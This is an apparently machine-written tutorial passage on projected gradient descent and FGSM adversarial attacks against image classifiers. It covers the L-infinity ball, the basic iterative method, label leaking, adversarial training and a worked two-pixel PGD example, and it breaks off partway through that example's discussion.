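# Projected gradient descent attacks in the L-infinity ball, with the cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner objective

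## Adversarial examples, the L-infinity ball and the one-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then misclassifies the photograph, often with high confidence. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is the standard way to search for such inputs. The attacker sets a small limit on how far each pixel value may move from the original, shifts every value a little in the direction that increases the model's error, brings any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. Each shift is a smaller version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes only one step.

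Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a model is and to generate altered images for training a more robust one, which is called adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) includes both uses. It reports the accuracy of four image classifiers, trained against a three-step PGD attack, under a 100-step one. The test set was 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The weakest classifier, a ResNet-101, got 71.0% of the photographs right before the attack and 46.5% after it. The strongest, a Swin-L transformer, went from 79.7% to 63.9%.

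### Logits, loss and the input gradient

A classifier, for present purposes, is a function that takes an image x and returns K numbers z_1, ..., z_K, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class y, so L = −log p_y. The loss here is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

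To do that, the attacker needs the input gradient g, which has one entry for each coordinate of the image. A coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. The entry g_i is the rate at which the loss changes as coordinate i alone increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

Computing g requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker works without the weights, but may know roughly what the architecture and training data were, or may be able to send the network inputs and see its outputs. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, although an image made to fool one network often fools another. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

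Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the model, because an image that survives one attack may not survive a stronger one. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst permitted perturbations. For the ResNet-101 above, AutoAttack (a fixed set of stronger attacks) lowered the measured robust accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2% on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same permitted changes.

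The gap can be far larger. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran an untargeted white-box PGD attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about pictures. In their most extreme setting, the attacker could change every colour value by up to 255 levels, the full range, so any image was allowed. LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, against 87.4% on clean images. One could probably guess some of the answers without seeing the picture, but the figure still looks more like a sign of a weak attack than of a strong model.

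### What an epsilon of 8/255 allows

All this presupposes a rule about which changes count as small. The commonest rule for images is the L-infinity ball. Given an original image x and a number epsilon, the ball contains every image x' with

|x'_i − x_i| ≤ epsilon, for every coordinate i.

The L-infinity norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so the rule limits how much each coordinate can change but not how many coordinates change. The "ball" is therefore a box. With two coordinates it is a square with sides of length 2·epsilon, with three it is a cube, and for an image it is the same shape in thousands of dimensions.

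If epsilon is 8/255 and pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range, in either direction. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 150 and 200 can take any red value from 92 to 108, green from 142 to 158, and blue from 192 to 208. All the other pixels can change by as much at the same time. Values must stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 3 can rise to 11 but can fall only to 0. The attacker cannot turn even one pixel from black to white, even if the rest of the picture stays the same.

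Papers report epsilon on different scales, which causes a good deal of confusion. Some, including *Defense That Attacks* (2025), write epsilon = 8 to mean 8/255. Others give epsilon on whatever scale the network receives after preprocessing. In the best-known illustration of FGSM, in which the GoogLeNet network relabels a picture of a panda as a gibbon, epsilon is 0.007. That is one level of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's input scale, but it would be nearly two levels on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone comparing two robustness figures first has to check which scale each epsilon uses.

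In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L-infinity ball by the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every coordinate changes by less than that. This argument works for epsilon below 1/255 but not for 8/255. For larger balls, the justification has to be that the images still look alike to people. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose their set of allowed perturbations on that ground in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later work. The ball matches perceptual similarity only roughly, since rotating a photograph by a degree or two leaves it recognizably the same picture but may change many of its pixel values by more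 than epsilon. It is best treated as a precise convention that lets different people measure the same thing.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The attacker's problem is now well defined: find the change d, with no entry larger than epsilon in size, that makes L(x + d) as large as possible. For a deep network nobody can solve this exactly in general. FGSM replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation, using the gradient at the original image:

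L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g_1·d_1 + g_2·d_2 + ... + g_n·d_n

This easier problem has an exact answer. Each coordinate has its own term in the sum and its own limit, and no coordinate's choice restricts another's, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is d_i = +epsilon. Where g_i is negative, it is −epsilon. Either way the term contributes epsilon·|g_i|. The best change as a whole is

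d = epsilon · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum is called the L1 norm of g.

For example, let g = (3, −1, 0.5) and epsilon = 0.1. The signs of g are (+, −, +), so d = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45.

The step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries because the box limits each coordinate separately. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient should therefore go to its limit, so the step ends at a corner of the box (apart from values that reach 0 or 1 first). If the attacker instead moves along the gradient itself, scaled until its largest entry reaches the limit, d is about (0.1, −0.033, 0.017) and the gain is only 0.34, because the second and third coordinates stop well short of their limits. The raw gradient direction would be the right one under a limit on Euclidean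 length, where moving one coordinate further leaves less for the others.

A targeted attack replaces the true class with a chosen class t and steps in the opposite direction, to x − epsilon·sign(g), where g is now the gradient of the loss for t. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this as maximising the probability of t, but that is strictly true only under the linear approximation of the loss.

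For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the worst point in the box exactly. The loss depends on x only through a single sum, weighted by a vector w, and always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class. The sign step moves the sum by epsilon times the L1 norm of w, which is the furthest any point in the box can move it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step with epsilon = 0.25. With three or more classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst point, even if every logit is linear in x, because the worst change for one wrong class may not be the worst for another.

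The same step also worked against deep networks. At epsilon = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of deep network then in use) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. This epsilon is a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST digits are close to pure black and white.

### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

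Changes too small to see can have a large effect because the L1 norm of the gradient adds up the sizes of all its entries. An ImageNet classifier typically takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 coordinates. Suppose the average gradient entry has a size of 0.001. At epsilon = 8/255, moving one coordinate then raises the loss by only about 0.00003. Moving every coordinate in the direction that raises the loss increases it by about 4.7, if the linear approximation holds. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, this divides that probability by roughly 110.

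The FGSM gain is large because the sign of each coordinate of the perturbation matches the sign of the gradient there, so all the contributions add up. If the attacker chose plus or minus epsilon at random for each coordinate, most of the contributions would cancel. The average gain would be zero and its typical size about 0.012 in this example (taking all the gradient entries to be equal in size), smaller than the FGSM gain by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of coordinates. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size that follows the gradient.

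Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most epsilon can shift the output by epsilon·m·n. Vulnerability need not grow in proportion to the number of pixels, because m can change as n grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures with their initial random weights, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the input dimension. Four times as many pixels would then about double the first-order damage. The result is only suggestive for trained networks.

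### Trusting one gradient across the whole ball

FGSM computes the gradient only at the original image and uses it to move all the way to a corner of the box, which can fail if the slope changes along the way. In the earlier example, g = (3, −1, 0.5) and epsilon = 0.1. If the slope of 3 in the first coordinate lasts only for the first 0.02 and then becomes −2, that coordinate contributes 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10 instead of the predicted 0.30, and the total gain falls from 0.45 to 0.05. Stopping the first coordinate at 0.02 would have given a gain of 0.21, but the attacker would have needed to compute the gradient again to know to stop there.

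In 2014 there was a principled reason to think that one gradient evaluation was enough for an attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", whereas earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, and a sign step exploits functions that are nearly linear in many inputs. Their main evidence was the success of such a crude attack, which supported the argument reasonably well.

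The account is no longer accepted as a complete explanation, though. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which every logit is exactly linear. The strict form of the account requires the original image and its FGSM counterpart to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that contradicts this strict form. The two images lay in different regions, and the line towards the FGSM image crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. A looser form is still tenable, because a function can bend many times and still increase in roughly its initial direction, as evidently often happens on ordinary networks.

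More recent work complicates the idea that linearity itself makes networks vulnerable. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) counted the boundaries between linear regions close to the data. The count fell late in training, at about the same time as accuracy under attack rose. They also zeroed the four largest activations in a small vision transformer. The boundary count rose from about 48 to 62, and the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, whereas zeroing four random activations made little difference. Clean accuracy also fell, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so zeroing the largest activations did more than move boundaries. The results are still broadly consistent with the derivation above, in which the first-order damage is epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient. That norm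 measures how steep the loss is, so a large linear region with a gentle slope does little harm.

An attacker who relies only on the gradient at the original image can miss some damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with this gradient, so a linear approximation would have predicted a fall in the loss. They also found that successful perturbations aligned less with the gradient as they grew larger. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), strongly discourages using FGSM for attack or defence because it works only if the gradient at one point predicts the model's behaviour throughout the neighbourhood. The obvious fix is to take a smaller step, recompute the gradient at the new point, and repeat.

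## How Kurakin and Madry turned one step into many

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) mainly wanted to know whether an adversarial image still fools a classifier after someone prints it and photographs the print. To compare different kinds of attack, they introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats a small FGSM step and clips the result after each step.

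### Small steps and a clip

BIM starts at the original image, X_0 = X, and then repeats

X_(N+1) = Clip( X_N + alpha · sign(g_N) )

Here g_N is the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy loss, recomputed at the current image X_N. The clip works on each coordinate i separately:

Clip(X')_i = min( 255, X_i + epsilon, max( 0, X_i − epsilon, X'_i ) )

The limits are measured from the original image X, not from the previous step, so the total change cannot exceed epsilon however long the attack runs. With epsilon = 8, a colour value of 250 that the gradient keeps pushing up by one level per step reaches the maximum of 255 after five steps and stays there.

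Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of alpha = 1, which is one level on the scale from 0 to 255. They set the number of iterations to the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25 · epsilon. For epsilon = 8 these are 12 and 10, so the attack takes ten steps. Both expressions give 20 at epsilon = 16. This heuristic lets the image reach the edge of the box while limiting computation, but it leaves few spare steps. At epsilon = 8 a coordinate needs eight steps in one direction to reach its limit, so if its first two steps go the wrong way and the other eight go the right way, it ends at 6.

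An untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces dull errors because many of the 1,000 classes are close relatives. A network that takes one breed of sled dog for another has hardly failed. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. The attacker finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image, and runs the same loop downhill on the loss for that class:

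X_(N+1) = Clip( X_N − alpha · sign(h_N) )

where h_N is the gradient of that loss at X_N. The step size and the number of steps stay the same. A success might turn a dog into an airplane.

The least-likely-class method was also by far the strongest of the three attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested them on Inception v3, an image classifier that got 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images right after ordinary training. FGSM reduced its accuracy to between 31% and 37% for epsilons from 2 to 32. At epsilon = 8, BIM reduced it to 26.4% and the least-likely-class method reduced it to 1.8%.

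Going from one step to ten gained the attacker a few percentage points, and changing the objective to target the least likely class, with the same number of steps, gained about 25 more. This seems odd, since the least likely class ought to be the hardest to reach. One possible reason is that the gradient of the true class's cross-entropy is close to zero when the network is almost certain of that class, whereas the gradient for the least likely class is not. Kurakin and colleagues did not test this. Evaluating this network with BIM alone would have put its robust accuracy at 26%, when the correct figure was below 2%.

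### Adversarial images on paper

For the physical experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and without controlling the angle or distance. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program crop the pictures automatically.

Their main measure was the destruction rate. It covers only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and it is the share of these that the network got right again after printing and photographing. These are the results at epsilon = 16:

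| Attack | Accuracy on the image files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method, which had fooled the network on nearly every image file, became the weakest attack, and FGSM became the strongest. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing easily destroy.

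The last column of the table supports them. For that experiment they chose images on which the attack had already worked, with the network at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. These confident errors survived being photographed better than errors on random images when they came from FGSM but, surprisingly, worse when they came from either iterative attack. Iterative attacks seem to reach high confidence by finely adjusting many pixel values to one another, and photographing the image seems to disrupt those adjustments. Tests with artificial distortions gave consistent results. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of those from the iterative methods.

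Each rate in the table comes from at most 102 images, and the images differed from one attack to the next, so gaps of a few points are not meaningful. The gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is too large to explain this way. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the photographs showed the prints roughly head-on, with no test of rotation or zoom. It introduces a method that optimises over a range of such transformations and produces examples that survive them. BIM's images are therefore fragile because the attacker optimised the loss on one exact file. Taking many steps does not by itself make an example fragile.

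### Label leaking

The companion paper was about defence. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and adversarial ImageNet images. Strangely, a network that they had trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, and 88.7% of images after an FGSM attack with epsilon = 8.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its single sign step is simple and predictable. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the adversarial image correctly when the attacker used the true label, and wrongly when the attacker did not. As evidence, they report that the effect vanished when they trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the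 least likely class, with accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. It also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. They advised using the network's own prediction instead of the true label in one-step evaluations.

Leaked label information is probably not the only reason a model can score higher under FGSM than on clean images. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks whose adversarial training examples were generated without the true labels. It offers a geometric explanation based on correlations between loss gradients at clean and altered images. For small epsilons, one of these correlations was slightly negative after one-step training. If the slope has reversed by the end of the step, a step along the original gradient can lower the loss. The linear approximation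 fails here as it did in the previous section, but this time training caused the failure. Under either explanation, a higher score under FGSM than on clean images is not evidence of robustness.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step least-likely-class examples. It classified about 74% of images correctly under that same attack at epsilon = 8, but only 3.0% under the iterative version, hardly better than the 1.8% for a network with ordinary training. They also saw no benefit from training on iterative examples, and wondered whether much larger models would be necessary.

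### Transfer between models

A black-box attacker can build adversarial images on another network and send them to the target. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often this works between four Inception networks at epsilon = 16. Among images that had already fooled the source model, FGSM examples fooled another model 47% to 59% of the time, BIM examples 30% to 46%, and least-likely-class examples 9% to 15%. They suggested that iterative attacks might overfit to the weights of one network, and concluded that one-step attacks are best for black-box use.

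FGSM's advantage is smaller than it appears from these figures. BIM fools the source model on more images than FGSM does, so its successes include harder images, which are less likely to fool the target model. When Kurakin and colleagues tested every altered image on the target, including those that had not fooled the source model, FGSM's error rate was only 1 to 10 percentage points higher than BIM's.

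Mądry and colleagues found the opposite order when they ran transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, between two independently trained copies of a network. With epsilon = 8, FGSM examples from one copy left the other with 21.3% accuracy, and seven-step PGD examples left it with 0.0%. Iterative examples therefore don't always transfer badly. The two sets of experiments differ in the images, the networks, epsilon and the step size, so it is unclear from them alone which difference matters.

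### The attack as half of a min-max problem

Kurakin and colleagues presented BIM as a convenient extension of FGSM. Mądry and colleagues came to nearly the same loop a year later from a different direction, by first writing down what a robust classifier should achieve:

min over theta of E[ max over d in S of L(theta, x + d, y) ]

Theta stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations (here the L-infinity ball), and E for the average over images x with labels y. The inner part is the attacker's search for the highest loss in the box, as described in the previous section. In the outer part, a trainer chooses weights that keep this highest loss low on average.

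Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1940s. Two other groups had already applied a version to neural networks, though only with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues added a serious attempt to solve the inner problem and a way to compare attacks by how close they come to the same maximum, which FGSM approaches in one step and PGD in many.

Under this formulation, a network is guaranteed to withstand every allowed perturbation of an image if the true inner maximum for that image is small enough. An attack finds only some point in the box, so a low loss there may just mean that the search missed points with higher loss.

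Training needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights, but the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, lets one ignore this change if the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation d* attains the maximum. The gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient of L(theta, x + d*, y) with d* held fixed. Adversarial training therefore runs PGD on each image, treats the results as ordinary training images and takes the usual step on the weights. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because ReLU units put kinks in the loss and PGD finds local maxima at best. They also state in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but they prove only that a step along the gradient raises it. When two perturbations tie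 for the maximum, lowering the loss at one can raise it at the other. Their experiments are more persuasive, since the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### Where PGD and BIM differ

Many papers use the two names as synonyms, and for the update rule they are right to. PGD repeats

x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + alpha · sign(g_t) )

where g_t is the loss gradient at x_t and Proj moves a point to the nearest point of the allowed set. For a box, that is the coordinate-by-coordinate clip of BIM. The name comes from optimisation, where people usually minimise: gradient descent on the negative loss is gradient ascent on the loss. An early version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues even calls the loop FGSM^k and credits it to Kurakin and colleagues. (The formula as printed has the gradient at x where it needs x_t. Anyone who codes it literally will never recompute the gradient.)

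BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point. BIM starts at the original image, while PGD, as Mądry and colleagues ran it, starts at a random point, with every coordinate drawn uniformly from its allowed interval. BIM is therefore deterministic, but PGD can give a different result on each run, so an attacker can restart it and keep the best one. A random start also makes the attack less dependent on the gradient at the original image, which training on one-step attacks can make misleading.

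A random start can weaken a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues tried FGSM after a small random perturbation. The perturbation strengthened the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, reducing accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, but weakened it on a PGD-trained one, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.3%. An attack with many steps may recover from a poor start.

BIM and PGD also differ in smaller ways. Kurakin and colleagues' clipping step includes the pixel range from 0 to 255, while the PGD formula includes such a range only if it is part of the definition of the allowed set. BIM came with a fixed step size and a rule for the number of steps, and PGD came with neither. PGD also applies to other sets, such as a ball in Euclidean distance, for which Mądry and colleagues stepped along the gradient instead of its sign.

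Later papers use the attack names even more loosely. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, runs "BIM" with a step of 0.15 · epsilon, and with 20 iterations for some of the white-box tests. At epsilon = 8, the step is 1.2 levels, and 20 iterations is twice the number Kurakin's rule gives. Readers can tell little about an attack's strength from its name unless they also know the starting point, step size and number of steps.

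### What many steps found that one step missed

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with epsilon = 8 and full access to the weights. The PGD attacks used steps of two levels. The entries are accuracies on the 10,000 test images:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
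| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples is the clearest evidence against one-step evaluation. Its accuracy under FGSM was 95.1%, higher than its clean accuracy, which is another instance of label leaking. Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, lower than that of the network trained only on clean examples. Mądry and colleagues add that at small epsilons the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar points, so the harm from FGSM training depends on epsilon.

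Madry et al. also warn against evaluating with FGSM alone, citing an earlier min-max paper that reported 70% accuracy at epsilon = 0.7 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably.

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered clean accuracy by eight points. The trained network's measured robustness kept falling as the attack grew longer. Compared with the 20-step attack, FGSM would have overstated robustness by ten points, and even the seven-step attack used in training would have overstated it by four.

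On MNIST, with epsilon = 0.3, a PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. Accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. It fell to 89.3% when the 100-step attack was restarted 20 times and a digit counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly every time. The error rate under this last attack was 10.7%, more than twice the 4.4% under FGSM.

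These results resolved the doubt Kurakin and colleagues had left about training on iterative examples, at least for small images. Network size mattered, since small MNIST networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every digit, although ordinary training made them accurate.

### Is PGD a "universal" first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Based on their experiments, Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD as the "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network that resists PGD should also resist every other first-order attack.

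1. The loss inside the box has many local maxima, and gradient methods can get stuck at any of them.
2. PGD runs from different random starts nevertheless end at very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, for networks with ordinary and with adversarial training, and found tight clusters without outliers.
3. The runs do not simply return to one peak. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles.
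4. So if much higher maxima exist, gradient methods will rarely find them, and another first-order attack should do little better than PGD.
5. Since practitioners solve almost all large optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods, resistance to PGD should cover nearly every attack in current use.

They called the fourth point a conjecture and said that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist. They modeled the claim on cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it.

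The evidence on clustering comes from only ten images, with 100,000 random starts for each. None of the starts produced an outlier, so for each image a better region is unlikely to attract more than about 3 in 100,000 random starts. Such a region could still exist, because in high dimensions a region can be wide and still contain very few of the starts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a box with sides just 1% shorter than those of the L-infinity ball has only about 1/(25 trillion) of its volume. A better maximum may draw in starting points from far away, but nothing guarantees that it does.

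All the runs also used the same loss and the same update rule, so their agreement shows only what that procedure finds. If a network's gradients carry no useful information, runs from every start may stall at similarly low losses, and the histogram will be just as tightly clustered.

A correctly classified point can also have a higher loss than a misclassified one. Suppose a network with ten classes assigns the true class a probability of 0.20 and each of the other nine about 0.09. The classification is correct, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.61. At another point in the box, the network assigns 0.49 to the true class and 0.51 to one wrong class. The classification is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first point. Clustered cross-entropy values therefore cannot rule out errors that this attack misses but one with a different objective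 would find.

On MNIST, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Nearly 3% of the digits were therefore classified correctly after the single run but misclassified after at least one of the others. Runs that end with almost the same loss can still end on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

The conjecture has held up rather well for the networks on which Mądry and colleagues based it. They released further models trained in the same way and invited others to attack them. On the *mnist challenge* (2017) leaderboard, 100-step PGD left 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. A later first-order attack on differences between logits lowered it to 88.85%. On the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD left 47.04%, ten restarts left 45.21%, and a later attack left 44.71%. In both cases, restarts lowered accuracy more than the later attacks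 did. In the original paper, PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss did no better than PGD on cross-entropy. However, AutoAttack has since measured a somewhat lower accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model.

The claim does not hold for PGD on every model. Mądry and colleagues report a counterexample: when perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance, PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of their MNIST network, and an attack that used no gradients did much better. They also narrowed the guarantee they described, from "any adversary" in the preprint's abstract to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the abstract of the 2018 conference version. PGD has a good record on networks trained against it in the L-infinity ball. Someone who tests a different kind of defence with PGD cannot rely on that record, and has to show separately that the model's gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

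## Running the attack step by step

The update rule gives one step of a PGD attack. A complete run also needs a starting point, a test for success and a rule for choosing which of the visited points to keep.

### The procedure

The inputs are an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, its true label y, the limit epsilon, the step size alpha and the number of steps. If the network already gets x wrong, the attacker can skip it, because it counts as an error anyway. Otherwise the attacker does the following:

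1. Add a random number between −epsilon and +epsilon to every coordinate of x, and bring any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit. This is the starting point x_0.
2. Run the network on the current point x_t, compute the loss for y, and backpropagate to get the input gradient g_t.
3. Replace every entry of g_t with its sign.
4. Take the step: u = x_t + alpha · sign(g_t).
5. Project u onto the L-infinity ball around x.
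6. Clip the result to the valid pixel range, 0 to 1. This gives x_(t+1).
7. Run the network on x_(t+1) and check whether the largest logit belongs to a class other than y.
8. Store x_(t+1) if it is the best point so far. A misclassified point beats any correctly classified one. Between two misclassified points, or two correctly classified ones, the higher loss wins.
9. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

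The starting point needs the same test, since random noise alone occasionally causes a misclassification. Testing every point takes little extra computation, because step 2 can then reuse the forward pass from step 7.

The order of preference in step 8 matters for cross-entropy. As the previous section showed, a correctly classified point can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, so a program that keeps only the point with the highest loss can discard a successful adversarial example.

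A restart repeats the whole list, and an image counts as robust only if no run fools the network on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this per-example accounting. Suppose one run on five images fools the network on the first and second, and another run fools it on the second and third. Each run alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the correct combined figure is 40%, because the network classifies only the fourth and fifth images correctly in both runs.

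### Projection is clipping

For the L-infinity ball, the projection in step 5 clips each coordinate, as in BIM. The squared distance from u is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the ball limits each coordinate independently, so minimising each term separately minimises the sum.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, defines the allowed set as the part of the ball that lies inside the pixel range. Steps 5 and 6 are then a single clip, with these limits for coordinate i:

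lower_i = max(0, x_i − epsilon)

upper_i = min(1, x_i + epsilon)

If a pixel's original value is 0.97 and epsilon is 0.1, the ball allows values from 0.87 to 1.07 and the pixel range allows values from 0 to 1, so the combined interval runs from 0.87 to 1.00. After a gradient step, clipping changes 1.03 to 1.00 and 0.85 to 0.87, and leaves 0.93 unchanged. Clipping to the ball and clipping to the pixel range give the same result in either order, because the original value lies inside both intervals. A program can compute the combined limits once, before the loop starts.

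Without clipping to the pixel range, the attack can produce values up to 1.07, which no image file can hold. The change to the image can also grow with every step if the limits are measured from x_t instead of x. Both mistakes make the model look less robust than it is. They are easy to catch by checking, after the attack, that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that no pixel differs from its value in x by more than epsilon.

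### An example with two pixels

Let a and b be the changes to two mid-range pixels, both originally 0.5, so that only the ball limits them. Suppose that the loss rises by

L = 2a + 0.5b − 8ab

and that the network misclassifies the image when L exceeds 0.2. With epsilon = 0.1, both a and b must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The gradient has two entries:

for a: 2 − 8b

for b: 0.5 − 8a

At the original image, both partial derivatives are positive. FGSM therefore moves to (0.1, 0.1), where the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.25. The actual gain is 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.17, and the attack fails. A shorter step in the same direction would gain less.

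PGD with a step of 0.04, started at the original image to keep the arithmetic simple, takes this path:

| Step | Point (a, b) | Gain L | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (2.00, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.087 | (1.68, 0.18) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.149 | (1.36, −0.14) |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.188 | (1.68, −0.30) |
| 4 | (0.10, 0) | 0.200 | (2.00, −0.30) |
| 5 | (0.10, −0.04) | 0.212 | (2.32, −0.30) |
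| 6 | (0.10, −0.08) | 0.224 | (2.64, −0.30) |
| 7 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.230 | (2.80, −0.30) |

The gradient for b changes sign when a passes 0.0625, between steps 1 and 2. Raising b increases the loss until a reaches that value and decreases it afterward. The change comes from the term −8ab, whose gradient is zero at the original image, so the gradient computed there cannot reveal it. PGD recomputes the gradient at (0.08, 0.08), where the gradient for b is negative, and starts lowering b.

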